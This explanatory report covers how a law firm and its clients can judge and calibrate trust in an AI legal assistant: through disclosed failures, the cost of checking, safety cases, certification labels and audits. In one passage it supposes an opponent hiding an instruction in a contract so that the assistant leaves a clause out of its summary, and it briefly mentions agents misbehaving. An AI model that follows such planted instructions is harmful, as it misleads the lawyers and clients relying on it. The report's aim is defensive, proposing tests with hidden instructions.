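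OpenAI has published cases in which its own AI agents misbehaved. These cases show deployers what can go wrong and what to test for. Deployers can't work out a failure rate from them unless OpenAI also says how many tasks its agents did and how thoroughly it looked for misbehaviour. A rival that has published nothing may have had fewer such cases, or may not have looked for them.

Online platforms' transparency reports contain far larger numbers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received about their decisions, how many decisions they reversed, and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Suppose a platform closes 100,000 accounts, 2,000 owners appeal, and the platform restores 600 accounts. It could truthfully report that it reversed 0.6 per cent of closures, or 30 per cent of those that people contested. Neither figure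 is the error rate, because some owners of wrongly closed accounts will not have appealed. To estimate that rate, the platform would have to review a random sample of all closures, including those nobody appealed.

Court records are the obvious place to look for a law firm's mistakes. Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. Judges have established the facts in these cases, so they are more reliable than most reports of AI errors. But the database includes only the false citations that someone caught and a court wrote about, and there is no matching count of the documents that lawyers drafted with AI.

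A client who searches such a database for the firm's name should therefore give more weight to finding a case than to finding none. If the firm has filed 100 documents that each contain an invented citation, and courts catch and write about one such document in 100 on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that the client will find nothing. Finding a case would be strong evidence that the firm's checks failed at least once, though the firm may have improved them since.

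### Whether disclosure should raise or lower trust

A disclosed failure is evidence about both the system and the organisation that disclosed it. Suppose a client expects 5 per cent of the firm's filed citations to be wrong, and the firm reports that it checked 300 and found 6 wrong, or 2 per cent. The client should now trust the citations more. A client who had expected 0.1 per cent to be wrong should trust them less. Both clients have some reason to trust the firm's reports more, because it looked for mistakes and published what it found.

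A company's count of its own failures is a fairly weak reason to trust it if nobody else can check the count. The company could disclose small failures to appear honest and keep quiet about large ones. Comparing two companies by how many failures they disclose is also unfair, because the one that looks harder will find more. Clients who chose a company just because it disclosed fewer failures would reward companies for not looking.

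The research on algorithm aversion suggests that people don't always respond to failures proportionately. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down whole driverless programmes. In the first, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in the second, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise also failed to report its crash fully to the regulator, so its case can't show how much trust a company would lose by disclosing such a crash promptly.

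Reimer told Sataua that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations, and that companies could earn more trust by being open about them. This is an expert's opinion, but an older experiment gives it some support. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with an automated aid. People who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance.

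Explaining the aid's failures raised people's trust in it even when the aid didn't deserve that trust. A deployer could therefore make people trust a bad system more by disclosing and persuasively explaining its failures. The firm can reduce this danger by publishing the error rate along with the reason. For example, it might report that 6 of the 300 citations it checked from the current version were wrong, and that 5 of those 6 were among the 40 tax citations because the assistant's database lacks recent tax decisions. A client with a tax dispute would then know to ask whether a lawyer had looked up every case.

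## Matching trust to the task

If the firm's lawyers looked up every case, read every document behind a summary and checked every line of every email, they would gain little from using an assistant. The firm has to decide which outputs they can use unchecked, and how much evidence it needs before allowing this.

### Describing a task

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when people hand it to an AI system, including how serious a failure would be, how hard it is to verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. The firm can choose its evidence by describing each task in terms of five properties.

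| | Routine email | Summary of a document | Case citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | An apology | A missed clause or deadline | A penalty from the court, or a lost argument |
| Reversibility | Easy to correct until someone sends it | Easy to correct until someone acts on it | Easy to correct until someone files it |
| Ease of checking | A quick read | Only by reading the whole document | A few minutes in the court records |
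| How often conditions change | Rarely | With each new kind of document | With new rulings, statutes and kinds of case |
| Whether anyone wants it to fail | Hardly ever | Possibly, if an opponent wrote the document | Opponents look for mistakes but can rarely cause them |

A small change to a task can greatly change its risks. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible but sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and they want stricter controls on sending. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of how students trust an AI agent, also treats sending an email to a professor as irreversible. Accepting a settlement offer by email is also a different task from confirming a meeting, even though the assistant drafts both emails in the same window.

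The last property determines how far past results apply. An opponent could hide an instruction to the assistant in a contract, asking it to leave a clause out of its summary. A thousand good summaries of ordinary contracts would be almost no evidence that the assistant would summarize that one accurately.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a new version of the assistant is right 98 per cent of the time on all three tasks. Let p be the chance that an output is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a check that catches any error. The lawyers should use the output unchecked when:

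(1 − p) × L < c

The left side is the average loss from not checking. The table applies the rule to some plausible costs.

| Task | L | c | Average loss if unchecked | Check? | Error rate below which checking stops paying | Clean trials needed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine email | $5 | $1 | $0.10 | No | 20% | About 15 |
| Summary | $3,000 | $200 | $60 | No | 6.7% | About 45 |
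| Citation | $10,000 | $40 | $200 | Yes | 0.4% | About 750 |

The last column comes from the rule of three. The lawyers should keep checking citations until the assistant is right more than 99.6 per cent of the time. Under the rule, 750 correct citations in a row are good evidence that it has reached that level. An assistant that is right 98 per cent of the time has almost no chance of producing such a run. But one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 47 per cent chance, and a single mistake raises the number of trials needed to about 1,200.

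The result for summaries is less certain because the firm can't easily tell how accurate they are. If they were right 90 per cent of the time instead of 98, the average loss would be $300, and the lawyers should read the documents. The firm could check the summaries' accuracy by comparing 45 of them with the full documents, which would cost $9,000.

Frequent updates can make this kind of evidence useless. A firm that files 100 citations a week needs seven and a half weeks to complete 750 trials. If the developer replaces the model every eight weeks, the firm can leave citations unchecked for only half a week before the next replacement. Unless the firm can show that the updates change very little, it might as well check every citation or pay the developer to keep one version available for longer.

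Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar rule for workers who can choose how long to check. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. The ideal worker checks each draft for about 12 minutes if 10 per cent contain an error, and for about 4 minutes if 2 per cent do. In both cases, 0.85 per cent of drafts reach clients with an error. In this model, a more accurate assistant saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach clients until it is good enough to leave unchecked. Faster checking does reduce them, so the firm's clients might benefit more from a link beside each citation to the relevant passage than from a more accurate assistant.

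Trusting a system too much also wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose more than 8.5 per cent of drafts contain errors, and a worker believes the rate is a tenth of what it really is. By Lijo's figures, this worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner but adds 33 minutes to everyone's combined time, because someone has to deal with the extra errors. A worker who believes the rate is ten times what it really is wastes only 7 minutes. Lijo tested overtrust on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. It let none through when given the true rate.

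*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses the choice between accepting an answer, rejecting it and paying for a stronger check. For example, software might estimate how likely a legal citation is to be right by confirming that the case exists and checking the quotations against it. Suppose a law firm pays $40 for a lawyer to read a citation, loses $10,000 if it accepts a false one, and wastes $200 of research if it discards a good one. The firm should then accept citations that the software rates above 99.6 per cent, discard those below 20 per cent, and have a lawyer read the rest. These thresholds work only if the software's estimates are calibrated.

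### What the rule leaves out

In practice, checks miss some errors. If the lawyers catch three false citations in four, a $40 check prevents $150 of the average loss and leaves $50. The check is still worth doing, but the remaining loss may be more than the assistant saves. The rule only compares checking with not checking, so it doesn't determine whether the firm should use the assistant for that task.

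*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using even with full review if checking an output takes much less work than producing it, as with extracting dates from a form, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. The paper recommends asking vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether its citations are traceable, since hardly any pilot projects report either. Buyers can also run the same input three times and look up the cited passages, which takes very little time or money.

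Lawyers also need time to check AI output. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that limits on time and attention can make careful checking impossible, so that workers delegate more or verify less. If a firm requires checking but doesn't reduce anyone's workload, its lawyers may delegate work to AI without checking it carefully.

The rule also depends on whose losses the firm counts. Suppose a false citation costs the firm $10,000 and its client another $90,000. Counting both lowers the acceptable error rate from 0.4 per cent to 0.04 per cent and raises the number of clean trials needed to about 7,500. A firm that counted only its own loss would stop checking far too early. Clients may also refuse a risk that is worthwhile on average, since one client bears the whole loss while the savings are spread over many.

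Finally, the rule treats each error separately. If 1,000 unchecked citations each have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, the firm should expect to lose about $30,000, usually through a few separate mistakes. If instead there is a 0.3 per cent chance that one flaw spoils all 1,000, the average loss is the same, but the firm could lose $10 million at once. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) similarly points out that everyone who uses the same AI summary of research gets the same error. Two lawyers who compare notes after reading the assistant's summary may therefore agree and both be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that the same can happen across organisations that buy the same system.

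### Evidence for each task

Routine emails need very little evidence of accuracy. For summaries and citations, each kind of evidence does a different job.

| | Routine email | Summary | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable commitment | None | A list of the documents that lawyers must read in full | A limit on errors in filed documents, with a refund if the firm exceeds it |
| Audit | None | Tests with hidden instructions and planted omissions | An outside check of a random sample, and a count of the planted errors that lawyers catch |
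| Attestation | None | Proof that the model and instructions are the ones the firm tested | The same, plus a check that the assistant can reach its database of court decisions |
| Track record | A few dozen drafts | At least 45 comparisons with the full text for each main kind of document | A running count of errors by version and area of law |

The table covers only accuracy. All three tasks may involve sending clients' papers to the developer, so a firm may need strong evidence about confidentiality even for an email. It could reasonably let lawyers use the assistant's emails unchecked and still forbid them to paste a client's medical records into the assistant.

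### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. The firm could use the same method to combine its evidence about citations.

Suppose it wants to claim that at most one in 200 of the case citations in its employment filings is wrong. It could argue as follows:

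1. At most 3 per cent of the assistant's citations are wrong. An outside librarian checked 1,000 and found 20 errors.
2. The lawyers catch at least 85 per cent of wrong citations. In a test, they caught 93 of 100 planted errors.
3. The assistant is still the one that the librarian tested. An attestation covers the model and its instructions, and the firm checks the database connection every day.

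If 3 per cent of citations are wrong and the lawyers miss 15 per cent of those, 0.45 per cent of filed citations will be wrong, or just under one in 200. To allow for chance, the limits in the first two steps are looser than the test results.

Setting out the argument makes its weak points easier to find. If the lawyers catch only 60 per cent of errors in a busy month, for example, 1.2 per cent of filed citations could be wrong. A critic might also object that the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, and the firm would then know which test to improve.

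People preparing a safety case can also end up defending a conclusion that everyone already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flying. The firm should therefore ask someone to look for reasons its claim might be false, and pay them the same whether or not they find any.

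### What labels do to trust

Most of the firm's clients will never read a safety case or an audit. A certification label, which shows that a product has passed an audit, can give them the result. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 people in Switzerland to choose a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as medical diagnosis. Participants rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, then again after learning that the system had a label. Average trust rose from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses and from 49 to 58 for high-stakes ones.

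This shows that labels can raise trust, but not that they make it more accurate. The systems were hypothetical, so nobody could check whether they deserved the increase. The gap in trust between high-stakes and low-stakes uses also shrank slightly, from 17 points to 15.

The label's criteria covered security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Reliability included keeping the service running, but the label gave no accuracy figure. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed the missing figure and worried that a label alone could produce "blind trust". A patient who trusts a diagnosis more because the software encrypts its data makes the same mistake as the shoppers who took a privacy seal as a general sign of honesty.

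*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) also found that labels raised trust, in three experiments with 1,206 people in total. One of the experiments compared high and low stakes and found no significant difference. A label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, although it did not show how well the system met them. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. That would be sensible if unlabelled systems were usually worse, but a good system may lack a label only because its maker never applied for one.

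*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal.

A label with several grades can lower trust as well as raise it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow or green labels. People trusted the products with green labels most and those with red labels least. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, so the experiment shows that people respond to grades but doesn't show that the grades are accurate. People also rated products without a label about as highly as those with a yellow one. A company expecting a red label would therefore do better without one, so buyers would rarely see red labels if labelling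 were voluntary.

Testing whether information makes trust more discriminating requires systems that differ in quality. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, had people make decisions themselves or delegate them to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when few systems were poor and too much when many were. Showing each system's accuracy helped them avoid the poor ones and improved their results, though less so when most systems were poor. It did not change how often they delegated. The firm should want a label to have this effect, improving people's choice of system without increasing their use of AI.

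Even with more information, participants underused good systems. Some saw both each system's accuracy and a score for the quality of its data, which together identified the good systems. They avoided the poor ones but delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time, and lost about a fifth of what they could have gained by always delegating. Irlenbusch concludes from the wider research that information improves calibration only when it helps people do something specific, such as tell reliable systems from unreliable ones or recognise a system's limits.

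With enough experience of a system, people can correct for a misleading label. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised their trust and made them less vigilant at first, but after they had used the system, its reliability mattered most. Certified systems that performed badly also disappointed people more than uncertified ones did. A client with one lawsuit will not see enough citations to learn this way.

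### Scope, expiry and notices of change

The firm could name the task on the label, which might read: "Case citations in employment law: 2 wrong in 300, checked in March. Does not cover tax or summaries." The experiments by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer did not test whether such a label would change people's trust in the summaries. Researchers could test this by showing the label to half of a group and asking everyone how much they trust the system on each task. If those who saw the label also trusted the summaries more, the label would be encouraging blanket trust despite its wording.

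People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. A count of errors in 300 citations is probably easier to understand than a benchmark score, but a label that gave such counts for twenty tasks would be as hard to read as an audit report. It would be better to show the client each result alongside the relevant output.

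A label also needs an end date. The label Scharowski and colleagues used lasts three years, with two audits during that time. That may suit a company's data protection policy, which changes slowly. But if a developer replaces its model every two months, the same label would cover 18 versions. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions they depend on, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A label on the firm's citations, like the firm's promise about them, should end early if the developer replaces the model.

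Users may not notice that a label has gone, so the firm also needs to tell them. A useful notice would identify the change, the tasks it affects and what to do until someone has tested the new version, for example, "The model changed on 3 March, so look up every citation until further notice." The developer could make such notices possible by warning the firm a month ahead and keeping the old version running while the firm tests the new one.

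Too many notices would have the same effect as too many false alarms. The firm could notify lawyers only of changes that affect what they should do, and log the rest. A change that affects only the tone of emails might not need a notice at all.

Sometimes the firm will have to withdraw assurances it has already given. A label that nobody can withdraw is a poor guide to the system's current reliability, however careful the first audit was. But if the firm discovers in May that the March version often cited overturned cases, changing the label will not help clients whose documents are already in court. The firm has to know which version produced each citation, find and correct the affected filings, and tell those clients.

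### Letting others read the evidence

Clients can also rely on an intermediary, such as a professional body or a large organisation's procurement office, to read the evidence for them. An intermediary can employ experts, demand documents that a single client would be unlikely to get, and compare several systems. Someone still has to choose a trustworthy intermediary, but many clients can share that work.

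Professional bodies can also pool results. A firm that files 20 citations a week would need about nine months to complete 750 trials, and the model would probably change before then. Forty such firms could finish in a week if they used the same version for similar work. A bar association, which represents or regulates lawyers, could collect the results, and should collect bad ones as carefully as good ones. It could then publish error rates for each area of law and tell its members when an update made the old figures unreliable.

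Procurement offices have more power over vendors because they control the money. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* (2024) recommends that governments lead in creating demand for AI certification, with help from private organisations that have large procurement budgets. Brundage and colleagues want governments to build audit requirements into their purchasing, especially in areas such as health and defence. A hospital group could refuse to buy a system unless the vendor accepted outside tests, gave notice of changes and let the group suspend the system.

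Both kinds of intermediary can create new problems. A procurement office may favour a cheap system if patients or clients are the ones harmed by its errors. If a bar association recommends one assistant, thousands of lawyers may start making the same mistake. Lawyers may also take "approved" on a list as permission to use a system for everything.

An approved list should therefore name tasks as well as products, and the firm can build those limits into its software. The assistant could let lawyers send routine emails after a quick read, but prevent them from filing a document until someone has opened each case it cites. Even a lawyer who never reads an audit would then have to look up the citations that the audit found unreliable. Opening a case doesn't guarantee that anyone has read it, so the firm would still need to plant errors from time to time.
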